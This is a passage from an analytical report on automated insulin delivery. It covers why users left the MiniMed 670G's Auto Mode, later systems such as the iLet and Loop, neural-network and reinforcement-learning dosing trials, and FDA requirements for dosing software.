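| Minimum automatic delivery for 2.5 hours | Enter a fingerstick reading |
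| Maximum automatic delivery for 4 hours | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| The sensor seemed to be reading too low | Enter a fingerstick reading |
| A fingerstick differed from the sensor by 35% or more | Enter another reading or recalibrate |
| No sensor reading for more than 5 minutes | Restore the signal or recalibrate, unless the gap ended by itself |

If the wearer didn't resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump went into Manual Mode. Suppose someone takes too little insulin for dinner, and Auto Mode reaches its maximum rate at 11 p.m. without bringing their glucose down. At 3 a.m. the pump switches to Safe Basal and sounds an alert. If the wearer sleeps through it, automatic dosing ends at 4:30 a.m.

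Changing the sensor, which lasted up to seven days, also put the pump into Safe Basal for up to 90 minutes. The wearer then had to calibrate the new sensor. Calibration was due at least every 12 hours, and Medtronic recommended calibrating three or four times a day. That could mean 28 fingersticks a week, not counting any that the pump prompted for other reasons.

Other exits were more abrupt. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* describes alarms that ended automatic dosing, including one for blocked insulin flow and one for high glucose. It doesn't give the glucose threshold, but the Study Smart flashcards list it as a prolonged reading above 250 mg/dL.

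These rules are sensible safety measures. If the maximum rate hasn't lowered glucose after four hours, the tubing may be blocked or the sensor may be wrong, and continuing to trust the algorithm could be dangerous. But a forgotten meal dose could also cause the high glucose, and a wearer who often forgot would keep losing automatic control when their glucose was highest.

Manual Mode also gave less protection than a wearer might have assumed. The pump went back to its programmed basal rates, which could be out of date after months in Auto Mode. Two features could stop insulin when glucose was low or about to be, but after leaving Auto Mode the wearer had to turn them on in a separate menu. The mandatory alarm at 50 mg/dL stayed on.

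To get back into Auto Mode, the wearer needed a working sensor and a new fingerstick reading, and couldn't have a bolus or a temporary basal rate in progress. Some alarms turned off the Auto Mode setting, according to Medtronic's *Returning to Auto Mode*, so the wearer also had to turn it back on. On the 770G, a later pump with the same algorithm, the wearer also had to wait five hours after an alarm that reset the pump, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard™ Auto Mode*.

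Wearers could turn automatic dosing off at any time through a short series of menus, which gave them a stronger override than BCOOLER's facility managers seem to have had. As with BCOOLER, though, the system could also leave automatic control on its own, and restoring it usually took some work.

### How many people stopped

Clinics in several places followed people who started the 670G as part of their ordinary care, and none assigned people to the pump at random.

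| Clinic | People who started | Stopped Auto Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 79, aged 9–61 | 26 (33%) at 12 months |
| Boston, first count | 83, aged 6–25 | 16 (19%) within months |
| Colorado | 92, mostly teenagers and young adults | 28 (30%) within 6 months |
| Australia | 71 children, average age 12 | 6 (8%) within 6 months, 4 more later |

The Stanford study, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019), enrolled 84 people, but five never returned for follow-up. Of the other 79, at least 22 had stopped using Auto Mode by three months and 28 by nine months. The number fell to 26 at a year, presumably because a few people had gone back to it. Sensor problems were the reason for 16 of the 26, or 62%. Three cited trouble getting supplies, three a fear of hypoglycemia, two a preference for injections and two sports. If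 the five who never returned had also stopped, the share of people who had stopped at a year would be 31 of 84, or 37%.

The Boston figures vary between reports. The Endocrine Society announced before its 2019 meeting that 16 of 83 patients (19%) had stopped, mainly because of calibrations and forced exits. At the meeting, Gregory Goodwin of Boston Children's Hospital gave a dropout rate of 38%. Healio's *Technology snags may limit adoption of current hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery system* (2019) reports both numbers and describes the 19% as people who had completely stopped using Auto Mode. medwireNews' *Real-world data highlight closed-loop frustrations for youth users* (2019) gives the 38% for a group of 93, so Goodwin had probably added patients and follow-up time. He may also have used a looser definition of dropping out.

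medwireNews contrasts the 38% with a dropout rate of just 5% in the trial that led to the pump's approval for this age group. Part of the difference probably comes from who was allowed into the trials. For example, the FDA describes a trial in children aged 7 to 13 that required at least four fingersticks a day, six months' experience with a pump and an HbA1c below 10%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months, and higher values mean worse control. In Colorado the average was 8.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the values followed a bell curve, nearly one in five of those youths would have been over the trial's limit.

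*Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (2020) reports the Colorado group's reasons for stopping in the most detail. People counted as having stopped if they used Auto Mode less than 10% of the time. They rated the system's worst features as calibrations, the number of alarms and the time needed to make it work. Some were also disappointed with their glucose control, and parents mentioned the expense.

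Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) covers another paper on the same 92 youths, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. Participants spent an average of 51% of their time in Auto Mode, and only 28 of the 92 had stopped using it. If those 28 were included in the average at close to zero, the other 64 must have averaged more than 70%. The article confuses time with people when it says that about half of the youths were still using Auto Mode after six months.

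Of the 28 who stopped, 21 also stopped wearing the glucose sensor. Auto Mode can't run without a sensor, so some of them may have given up on the sensor and lost automatic dosing as a result. In a study that recorded only time in Auto Mode, their stopping would look like a judgment about the algorithm.

### Why some clinics lost fewer users

The Australian children were much less likely to stop. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports that 97% had worn a glucose sensor before, which may have prepared them for the work, although the Boston patients had used sensors too. The Australian children were also younger on average, so their parents probably did more of the work. Even in this group, average time in Auto Mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

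Better training may help. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and teenagers moved directly from injections to the 670G with a structured program, and nobody dropped out in the first three months. Those who had never worn a sensor did as well as those who had. But 18 of the 28 Colorado youths who stopped did so after the first three months, so a three-month study would miss many of the people who eventually stop.

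Older adults seem to have used Auto Mode more consistently. The limbic, a medical news site, reports that among 276 users, those aged 60 and over were in Auto Mode 85% of the time, and their use stayed stable over a year. Users under 26 averaged 71%, and their use declined. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, cites a diverse group of adults in which 31% of those with an automated system never turned on automatic dosing. Studies like the one at Stanford don't capture that decision because they follow people after they start.

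### What users gained by staying

Automatic dosing improved glucose control on average. In the trial behind the original approval, 94 adults and 30 adolescents used the 670G for three months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the adolescents' time in the target range rose from 60% to 67%, about 1.7 more hours per day, and the adults' rose from 69% to 74%. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. The trial had no control group and compared participants with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention they received.

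The randomized trial *Six Months of Hybrid Closed-Loop Versus Manual Insulin Delivery* is stronger evidence. It assigned 120 adults either to hybrid closed-loop control or to choosing their own doses from fingerstick readings. The closed-loop group spent more time in the target glucose range, had better HbA1c and got more satisfaction from managing their diabetes. But the comparison group had no continuous sensor guiding its doses, so the benefit combines the effects of the algorithm and the sensor.

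In ordinary care, people who spent more time in Auto Mode also had better glucose control. Lal and colleagues found that more time in Auto Mode was associated with lower HbA1c at every visit. *Increased proportion of time in hybrid closed-loop "Auto Mode"* (Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues, 2020) also links more time in Auto Mode to better glucose control among adolescents and young adults. In Boston, the average improvement in HbA1c had disappeared by 24 months, but patients who used Auto Mode more than 57% of the time maintained their improvement.

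The pump's exit rules could produce this pattern even if automatic dosing had no benefit, so the pattern doesn't show that those who left made a mistake. Suppose two wearers have exactly the glucose levels they would have had in Manual Mode. One rarely goes above 200 mg/dL and is almost never sent back to Manual Mode. The other often forgets meal doses, spends long periods above 250 mg/dL and is sent back repeatedly. The first will have more time in Auto Mode and a better HbA1c.

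In Colorado, the people who kept using Auto Mode also tended to have lower HbA1c before they started. Each additional percentage point multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7. Someone who calibrates on time and counts carbohydrates carefully will tend to have better glucose control with any pump, and will also find it easier to stay in Auto Mode. The Australian study found no such difference, but only ten people in it stopped, so it could easily have missed one.

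Even if the average benefit was real, the people who left may have done so because the system wasn't helping them much, as some of the Colorado youths said. HbA1c also doesn't measure interrupted sleep or time spent on fingersticks. A person could reasonably decide that a small improvement wasn't worth being woken several nights a week.

But leaving Auto Mode wasn't always the right choice. In Colorado, HbA1c fell most among users who started with the highest values, who were also the most likely to stop. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, since unusually high values tend to come down on their own. Researchers could find out who was worse off for leaving by offering a random half of struggling users extra help to stay in Auto Mode, then comparing both halves, including the people who stopped anyway.

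### Ejection, rejection and distrust

If a pump log shows 50% of time in Auto Mode, the system may have exited the mode automatically, the wearer may have turned it off, or both. Neither necessarily means that the wearer distrusted the doses.

The 670G forced users out of Auto Mode even when they wanted to stay in it. Goodwin said, "It kicks you out of automode." *Real-world, patient-reported and clinic data from individuals with type 1 diabetes* (2021) surveyed people who had started Auto Mode. Of 132, 80 were still using the 670G after a year and completed the questionnaires. Among these respondents, 40% disliked the frequent exits and more than half said alarms interrupted their sleep.

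Wearers themselves chose to stop using automatic dosing, often after the system had repeatedly switched them out of it. Operators at Google wanted automation to save them work, whereas 670G users complained that it added work. The 670G automated basal dosing but added calibrations, alerts and exits from automatic mode, so some people had less to do with the feature off. Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021, and *Closed-loop systems* says the company's next generation improved many of the features that had driven users away.

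Distrust of the doses is harder to find in these studies. The clearest sign is that three of the 26 people at Stanford who stopped cited a fear of hypoglycemia, though they may have feared low glucose in general rather than the algorithm's doses. In the 2021 survey, fear of hypoglycemia fell over the year among both participants and parents, but those results exclude people who had left, some of whom may have been more afraid.

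These counts probably understate distrust, though, because the studies mostly put complaints about the sensor in a separate category. A falsely high reading can make the pump deliver too much insulin, so a wearer whose sensor reads 180 when a fingerstick reads 110 has good reason to doubt the next dose, even if the algorithm is working perfectly. Lal and colleagues give only one reason for each person who stopped, so they would probably have counted this wearer under "sensor issues".

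People did worry about trust before they had used such systems. The Hospitalist describes interviews and focus groups with 284 people, published in 2017, in which trust and control was one of three main themes. Adults and parents wanted to know about accuracy, safety and the quality of the algorithm, while adolescents cared more about how the device looked and felt. People who started the 670G had presumably settled enough of these doubts to try it, and a study of why users stopped wouldn't include those who never trusted it enough to start.

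## Later insulin systems, user-built software and learned dosing

Most people who now have both an insulin pump and a glucose sensor seem to leave automatic dosing on. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, 2026) surveyed adults with type 1 diabetes at a large academic health system in 2024 and 2025. Of the 594 respondents who had both devices, 515 (87%) said they used automatic dosing at least five days a week. In the Colorado clinic, by comparison, about 70% of those who started the MiniMed 670G were still using Auto Mode after six months, even though using it 10% of the time was enough to be counted.

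Those figures probably exaggerate the change. The Colorado researchers followed everyone who started, while the 594 don't include people who had given up their pump altogether. Only 18% of the people Everett invited replied.

*Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* gives a fairer comparison because it followed people for 12 months after they started the Omnipod 5, a newer system. Nine stopped using it. The study's rates for other events imply a group of about 100, so roughly 9% stopped, compared with 33% at Stanford after a year on the 670G. Three gave user preference as the reason, and two stopped over safety concerns about user error. The other four reasons were connection problems, a skin reaction, a pregnancy and a move abroad.

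The lower stopping rate can't be credited to better algorithms alone, because several things changed together after the 670G. Newer algorithms give some correction doses automatically. Newer sensors also need no routine fingerstick calibration, the chore that 670G users complained about most, and clinics have had years to learn how to prepare people for automatic dosing.

### What four commercial systems learn from the wearer

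Medtronic's MiniMed 780G builds on the PID design of the 670G and adds automatic correction doses. Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5 both use glucose forecasts to adjust insulin. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, the Omnipod 5 uses model predictive control (MPC). Every five minutes it predicts glucose for the next hour and delivers a tiny dose if one is needed. Of these systems, Beta Bionics' iLet learns its settings from the wearer's data to the greatest extent.

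Marks, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, explain what each system adapts from:

| System | What automatic dosing draws on | What the wearer can set |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Recent total daily insulin | Basal rates, carbohydrate ratio, correction factor, glucose target |
| Control-IQ | Less history than the others; a daily total that the wearer enters mainly sets upper and lower limits | Basal rates, carbohydrate ratio, correction factor, weight, daily total |
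| Omnipod 5 | Average daily insulin over the last four or five pods | The same as the 780G |
| iLet | Body weight at first, then insulin history and glucose patterns | Weight and a glucose target |

The Omnipod 5 uses disposable pumps, called pods, that each last about three days. Its algorithm averages the wearer's daily insulin use over several pods, or roughly the past two weeks. For someone who has averaged 40 units a day, it starts basal insulin at half that, 20 units a day or about 0.83 units an hour, then raises or lowers the rate as glucose changes. According to *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®*, wearers can choose targets from 110 to 150 mg/dL for different times of day. A wearer who finds the automatic dosing too aggressive can therefore raise the target permanently, which the 670G did not allow.

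Pumps usually let people program a maximum basal rate and a maximum bolus, which protect against typing errors when someone gives a dose by hand. Marks and colleagues point out that these limits don't restrict the algorithm in any of the systems. A parent who lowered the maximum basal rate would not make the automatic dosing more cautious.

### When the learned history is wrong

A sudden change can cause more trouble when a system learns more from past doses. Some people need so much insulin that a pump cartridge runs out in a day or two. Their doctors sometimes prescribe insulin at twice the usual strength, although the insulin's label warns against using it in pumps. The pump measures volume and can't detect the strength. If it has learned that the wearer needs 100 units a day, it will keep delivering a similar volume, which now contains 200 units.

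Marks and colleagues therefore advise erasing the learned history with a factory reset on the iLet, the Omnipod 5 and the 780G. The 780G allows this only once in the pump's lifetime, and the wearer must spend at least 48 hours in manual mode before automatic dosing can restart. Control-IQ needs no reset, because the wearer can enter half the daily total.

Glucose results don't show which approach is best. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, compared results for 213 adults at a London hospital group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, time in the target range rose by 21 percentage points with the 780G, 15 with the Omnipod 5 and 10 with Control-IQ. But the systems used different sensors, and the researchers warn against concluding that one is better. They also took their later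 data from periods when people wore the sensor at least 70% of the time, so the results describe people who kept wearing it.

### Alarms in current systems

Automatic dosing systems still interrupt their users with alarms. In Everett's survey, about half of these users had alarms several times a day, compared with a third of people who had a sensor but no pump.

| Often or always | Automatic dosing (515 people) | Sensor only (244 people) |
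|---|---|---|
| Found alarms disruptive | 32% | 21% |
| Ignored alarms | 36% | 20% |
| Overcorrected low glucose after an alert | 34% | 26% |
| Found alarms effective | 60% | 54% |

The first three differences remained after Everett adjusted for age, gender and years with diabetes. The survey can't show that automation caused them, because people with less stable glucose may be more likely to choose an automatic system, but automation could plausibly contribute. The pump and sensor have separate alarms, and one episode of high glucose may set off a pump, a phone and a watch, and the wearer has to silence each one. Everett also lists alarms for switching between automatic and manual operation and for when the algorithm can't safely determine a dose, so the forced exits that annoyed 670G users haven't disappeared.

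People may ignore an insulin pump's alarms out of trust or exhaustion. One wearer may ignore a high-glucose alert because the pump is already correcting the high glucose and usually succeeds. Another may be so tired of alerts that they miss the one about a blocked tube.

The overcorrection figure points to a different problem, in which the wearer and the algorithm both control glucose, each without exact information about what the other has done. When glucose is falling, the pump has usually cut insulin before the alarm sounds. If the wearer then eats as much as they would have without a pump, both corrections take effect, glucose climbs too high, and the pump adds insulin.

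### The iLet: a pump without dose settings

The iLet's designers removed almost everything the wearer could adjust. To start the pump, the wearer enters only a body weight, which sets the initial estimated need at 0.6 units per kilogram a day, or 42 units for someone who weighs 70 kg. At meals, the wearer picks breakfast, lunch or dinner and says whether the carbohydrate content is usual, more or less. The pump immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates the meal needs, and learns from experience how much each kind of meal announcement requires.

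The iLet's wearer can't give or change a dose by hand, even to correct high glucose. The only way to adjust the dosing is to move the glucose target 10 mg/dL above or below the standard 120, and the target can differ for part of the day. If the sensor fails, the iLet keeps delivering basal insulin on a pattern it worked out from earlier data, rather than on settings a person programmed. It still responds to meal announcements, and it gives corrections when the wearer enters a fingerstick reading.

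*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet and 107 to their usual treatment with a continuous glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. The iLet group also spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. This was a stronger test than many earlier ones because the comparison group also had sensors, and 30% already used hybrid closed-loop pumps.

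The iLet dosed insulin automatically for a median of 96% of the trial. That figure includes time without sensor data; the iLet had sensor data for dosing 89% of the time. On the 670G, the comparable state, Safe Basal, was a step toward leaving automatic control. Much of the large apparent gain in reliance over the 670G may therefore come from the iLet's design, which has hardly any manual mode.

The stopping rate was less impressive. Nineteen people (9%) stopped using the iLet within the 13 weeks, compared with 10 of 92 (11%) who had stopped using the 670G after three months in Colorado, without the support of a trial. About 24% of the iLet group made at least one unscheduled visit, compared with 8% of the others. Some extra visits are to be expected with a new device.

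Severe hypoglycemia was more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years against 10.8. These rates correspond to about 10 episodes in the iLet group and three in the other, so few that the difference could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a real increase, which would matter a great deal to a wearer who can't reduce a dose.

### Who minded losing control

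Most trial participants in every age group, including people who had used other automatic systems, said in questionnaires that they would recommend the iLet. People who started with a higher HbA1c benefited more. Hirsch, one of the investigators, suggested in UW Medicine's *Study: 'Bionic pancreas' improves type 1 diabetes control* that the results could matter most for the many patients who don't manage their diabetes closely.

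*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* fits that suggestion. It studied adolescents with high HbA1c who tried a different, fully closed-loop system that needed no carbohydrate counting or mealtime doses. 82% were happy to have the system control their glucose automatically, and 95% would recommend it. But 27% thought it responded poorly, particularly when their glucose was high, and some complained about alarms.

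Other people did mind. Campbell (2024), in *A Qualitative Analysis Using the iLet Bionic Pancreas in Primary Care*, describes interviews with adults who moved to the iLet from injections. Lack of control and trust in the device was one of five main themes. These people had been choosing every dose themselves, so the iLet took more decisions away from them than it would from someone with an automatic pump.

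People may still want to influence the dose after the settings are removed. A wearer who wants more insulin could announce a meal they aren't going to eat, which would work once but might lead the pump to learn the wrong dose for real meals. Clinicians also have a workaround. For double-strength insulin, Marks and colleagues recommend entering a 200-pound person's weight in the iLet as 100 pounds. A labeled dose setting would make such a change easier for the next nurse or doctor to spot.

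### Loop and OpenAPS: software that users could change

Some people with diabetes wanted more control than any company offered, or couldn't get a commercial system. Cleal notes that these systems were not available, accessible or affordable everywhere. Members of the online community that formed around the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting wrote their own software and published the code.

Loop is an iPhone app that Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed in 2015. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The phone receives sensor readings, forecasts glucose and sends commands to the pump through a small radio bridge, usually to raise or lower basal insulin temporarily. The first compatible pumps were older Medtronic models. The project was possible because these pumps had a security weakness that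 let them accept unsecured remote commands.

Loop's forecast is roughly

forecast = present glucose − S × (insulin still to act) + S × (carbohydrate still to absorb)/R + short-term adjustments,

where S is the correction factor and R is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. The short-term adjustments account for the recent trend and for errors in recent forecasts. Suppose glucose is 160 mg/dL, S is 50 and R is 10. If one unit has yet to act and 20 grams have yet to absorb, the forecast before adjustments is 160 − 50 + 100, or 210, and Loop would add insulin. If the wearer has learned that one unit really covers 12 grams, they can change R, and the forecast falls to about 193.

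The wearer supplies the most important numbers in the model, so Loop learns much less than the iLet. Users can check the forecast against what happened, change a setting, or read the code to find out why a dose changed. Anyone with the skill can also alter the code, and the people Lum and colleagues studied ran several variants. A mistake in R affects the dosing around every meal until someone notices it.

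OpenAPS, which also became public in 2015, took a similar approach on a small separate computer. It records a written reason for each decision, such as the predicted glucose that led it to cut the basal rate. An engineer puzzled by BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint would have found a log like that useful. OpenAPS also has an optional tool, Autotune, that uses past data to suggest changes to the wearer's settings within fixed bounds.

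### Who stopped using Loop

Lum and colleagues followed 558 people for up to six months after they started Loop. Average time in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The reported rate of severe hypoglycemia fell from 181 to 18.7 episodes per 100 person-years, but that comparison is weak because the earlier figure came from participants' memories of the previous three months, while the researchers reviewed each later report. Some people may also have started Loop because their hypoglycemia had recently been worse than usual.

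Among the 481 who kept sending data, Loop was adjusting basal insulin for a median of at least 83% of the time. Lum and colleagues could confirm that 15 of the other 77 had stopped using it, so the stopping rate was between 3% and 14%. The rate among everyone who enrolled could have been higher, because the team excluded more than 200 people who had provided little or no data, and some of them may have stopped early.

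Even 14% would be low compared with the 670G's rate, but these users were unusual. They had assembled the system themselves, their average HbA1c was already 6.8%, and 70% of those who reported household income had at least $100,000 a year. Of the 53 who had used an automatic system before, 37 had used the 670G. Their move to Loop suggests that some people who left the 670G still wanted automatic dosing.

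The same project later looked at a wider group of 874 Loop users, of whom 46 (5.3%) said they had stopped using it. Older users and those who didn't trust Loop were more likely to have stopped. This is a clearer link between distrust and stopping than the 670G studies found, although it doesn't show which came first. Several bad nights might make someone both lose trust in Loop and stop using it.

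When asked directly why they had stopped using Loop, 28% chose "I decided to try something else" and 22% said it hadn't helped as much as they had expected. In interviews with 19 of those who stopped, people mentioned the mental burden and the difficulty of adjusting the settings. Some worried that their doctor would disapprove, and others doubted that Loop could handle exercise, very low doses or pregnancy. Some found that the control that drew people to Loop had become a chore, and they thought expert help with the settings would have made it easier.

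### A neural network that copies a controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia replaced the whole dosing algorithm with a neural network in a small trial of what they called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. None of the commercial systems above does this. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology center, described the study as the first clinical trial of a "data-driven artificial pancreas system".

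The network learned to copy an existing MPC algorithm. The team ran that algorithm in simulation for about 4.5 million patient-days and trained the network to give the same doses. Fifteen adults then stayed at a hotel for two 20-hour sessions, one with each controller, in random order. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report the results in their review of seven randomized trials:

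| | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Time to compute a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, which is tiny. But a small average difference doesn't rule out a rare large error, and a test of 15 people over 20 hours would be unlikely to reveal one. The researchers call for outside safety supervision of such networks because their decisions are hard to inspect.

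The benefit was faster computation, which could let a good algorithm run on a cheap pump. The network had no chance to find a better way to dose, so the case for trusting it rests mostly on the algorithm it copied. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review from September 2026, likewise predicts that machine learning's near-term role will be to make proven controllers more efficient.

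A second trial in the Rodrigues review used a similar network, shrunk to 11 kilobytes. Six adults used the system, called AIDANET, at home for a week under remote monitoring. Without any meal announcements, they spent 68% of the time in range. The result is promising, but the sample is small.

In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a system that used a neural network to detect unannounced meals and delivered insulin for them. It detected 83% of meals, after about 26 minutes on average, but 17% of its detections were false. Each false detection could lead to insulin for food nobody had eaten, so the size of the automatic dose matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

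### Reinforcement learning with a doctor's approval

Policies trained by reinforcement learning (RL) have reached patients in hospitals, where doctors approve the doses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built theirs from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. Training had three parts:

1. A patient model learned to predict how glucose would respond to insulin.
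2. A policy practiced on that model and earned rewards for keeping glucose in range.
3. The training also pulled the policy toward doses that doctors had actually given, to keep it from trying dangerous ones.

The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L, or about 38 mg/dL. With an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at 100 mg/dL could actually be at 62, which is hypoglycemia. Steering the system toward doctors' doses and having doctors review its output were therefore important safeguards.

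The team introduced the system in stages. An expert panel first compared its recommendations with those of 15 doctors on past cases. The system's doses were closer to the panel's than the junior doctors' doses were, but not as close as the senior doctors'. Endocrinologists then reviewed its plans at the bedside for 20 patients. Finally, 16 inpatients received its doses for five days, and doctors accepted 90.2% of its recommendations.

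Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last, with no severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, and people hospitalized for poor glucose control often improve with regular meals and daily attention.

A larger trial dealt with that problem. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what appears to be the same system, from an overlapping team, in 149 inpatients at three Chinese hospitals. Time in range over five days was 76.4% with the system's recommendations and 73.6% with doses from senior endocrinologists. The trial was designed to show that the system was at most six percentage points worse, and it did, but it doesn't show that the system was better.

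Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. But the trial had assigned those patients to follow the system's advice, so a doctor would presumably have wanted a good reason to depart from it. Doctors could still write a different dose.

People who dose themselves have been less willing to follow adaptive advice. In another trial that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed, adults who injected insulin tried a calculator called ABC4D, which adjusted mealtime doses using similar past meals. They accepted 79% of its recommendations, compared with 94% of those from an ordinary calculator, and tended to make larger cuts to its suggested doses. Their glucose control was no better with ABC4D. The reviewers suggest that distrust may have kept the calculator from helping, but the users may also have been right to reject some of its doses.

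### No sign of an RL insulin pump on the market

As of late 2026, no RL policy for dosing insulin appears to be on sale. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a July 2026 review, describes an RL method for controlling pumps that was tested on virtual patients. Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026), in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, are still developing a system that would recommend doses from sensor data. For patients recovering from heart surgery, *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports a policy that learned entirely from old records. In tests on patient data, rather than in treatment, its doses compared well with those of clinicians.

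Moving from a hospital ward to a pump would remove the main protection in the Shanghai trials, which was a doctor's review of the next 24 hours' plan during morning rounds. A pump that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many while the wearer is asleep, so software would have to do the checking. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) propose two mechanisms for this, one that guides the policy toward safe doses and one that corrects unsafe doses. They say that concerns about safety and training efficiency have so far kept such controllers out of clinical use.

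## What regulators and standards require before a learned controller may act

A company that wants to sell insulin-dosing software in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration that people can use it safely. The owner of an office building can usually let new software run the chillers without asking a regulator. A US fusion company needs a license for the radioactive material in its machine, but the reviewers look mainly at radiation, not at how the machine controls its plasma.

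These requirements depend more on whether switching the controller off makes people safe than on how much the controller learns. A fusion reaction stops by itself when control fails, and a chiller plant can go back to its old control rules. But stopping an insulin pump doesn't remove the insulin it has already delivered, so the FDA has to evaluate the dosing itself.

### What the FDA asks of insulin software

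The MiniMed 670G went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In July 2019, Tandem asked for an easier route for Control-IQ, and five months later the FDA created a new category of moderate-risk device. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the category into regulation. It covers software that calculates drug doses from inputs such as glucose readings and sends commands to a connected pump. Other companies can now sell such software after showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market and meets these conditions, among others:

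| Subject | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| Dosing | Clinical data from realistic use by the intended users, covering each type of insulin or explaining why one needs no data |
| Human factors | A study showing that an intended user can operate the device safely |
| Lost communication | Tests showing that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns |
| Bad data | A design that keeps operating safely when data arrive outside the specified range |
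| Records | A stored log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and connections |
| Training | A plan for users and healthcare providers |

The regulation doesn't set a maximum dose or a particular fallback. The maker chooses both, and the FDA decides whether the evidence supports them, so systems on the market can behave differently when they lose the sensor. The Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without a reading, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. In that mode, the wearer gets no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. The 670G switched to a constant rate after five minutes.

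The required log would be useful for studying reliance, but it doesn't have to include changes between automatic and manual dosing, or who made them. The regulation's minimum list covers alarms and the wearer's responses to them, along with every command and lost connection. A company could meet that minimum and still be unable to tell how many of its users turned automatic dosing off and how many were switched to manual by the pump. Many makers probably record these changes anyway.

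The label must also name each compatible insulin and its concentration, though doctors can still prescribe a different strength.

The FDA doesn't treat clearance as proof that the software will always dose correctly. MobiHealthNews quotes the agency's warning that wrong calculations and delayed doses "can still occur" in a system that has passed the reliability assessment.

These conditions apply whether or not the software learns. The FDA cleared an Omnipod 5 algorithm under the same regulation in December 2025, about six months after receiving the application (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2025). Medtronic's software for predicting low glucose followed in February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). Even software that only pauses and resumes insulin at set glucose levels falls under the regulation, though FDA's *Product Classification* gives it a separate product code.

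An RL policy might have more trouble with this route. A new product can use different technology from the older one only if the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA could reasonably decide that a neural network choosing every dose raises such questions, and ask for a fuller review.

People who build Loop or OpenAPS for themselves don't go through regulatory review, because they aren't selling a device. In 2019, the FDA warned against using unauthorized diabetes devices after a report of an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. It later cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that a nonprofit had prepared for review.

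### Approving later changes in advance

FDA clearance applies to a particular version of the software, which is a problem for makers who expect to retrain a learned controller. To address this, a maker can describe future changes in the original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the company can then make the changes the FDA has already authorized without submitting a new application. The FDA first finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

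Suppose an insulin controller includes a meal-detecting network like the one that Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested, which found 83% of meals, with 17% of its detections false. The maker wants to retrain it every year. In this hypothetical plan, the maker would commit to:

1. Collect new data from the same kinds of people that the current clearance covers.
2. Retrain the network without changing its inputs or the size of the dose that follows a detection.
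3. Test it on meals that played no part in the training.
4. Release it only if it finds at least 83% of meals and no more than 17% of its detections are false.

If the FDA authorized this plan, the maker could release any retrained version that passed its tests. A version that found 90% of meals with 20% false detections would fail, even though some wearers might prefer it. The plan would also need separate tests for groups such as young children, because a network can improve on average while getting worse for some users.

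If the network became so good that the maker wanted to tell wearers they could stop announcing meals, this plan couldn't cover the change. The change would turn a hybrid system into a fully automatic one and make missed meals much more dangerous. The maker would need to submit a new application with new clinical evidence.

Current insulin pumps adapt to the wearer daily without changing their software. The Omnipod 5, for example, updates its average of the wearer's insulin use. The cleared version does this for everyone, so the maker presumably doesn't need a change plan for it.

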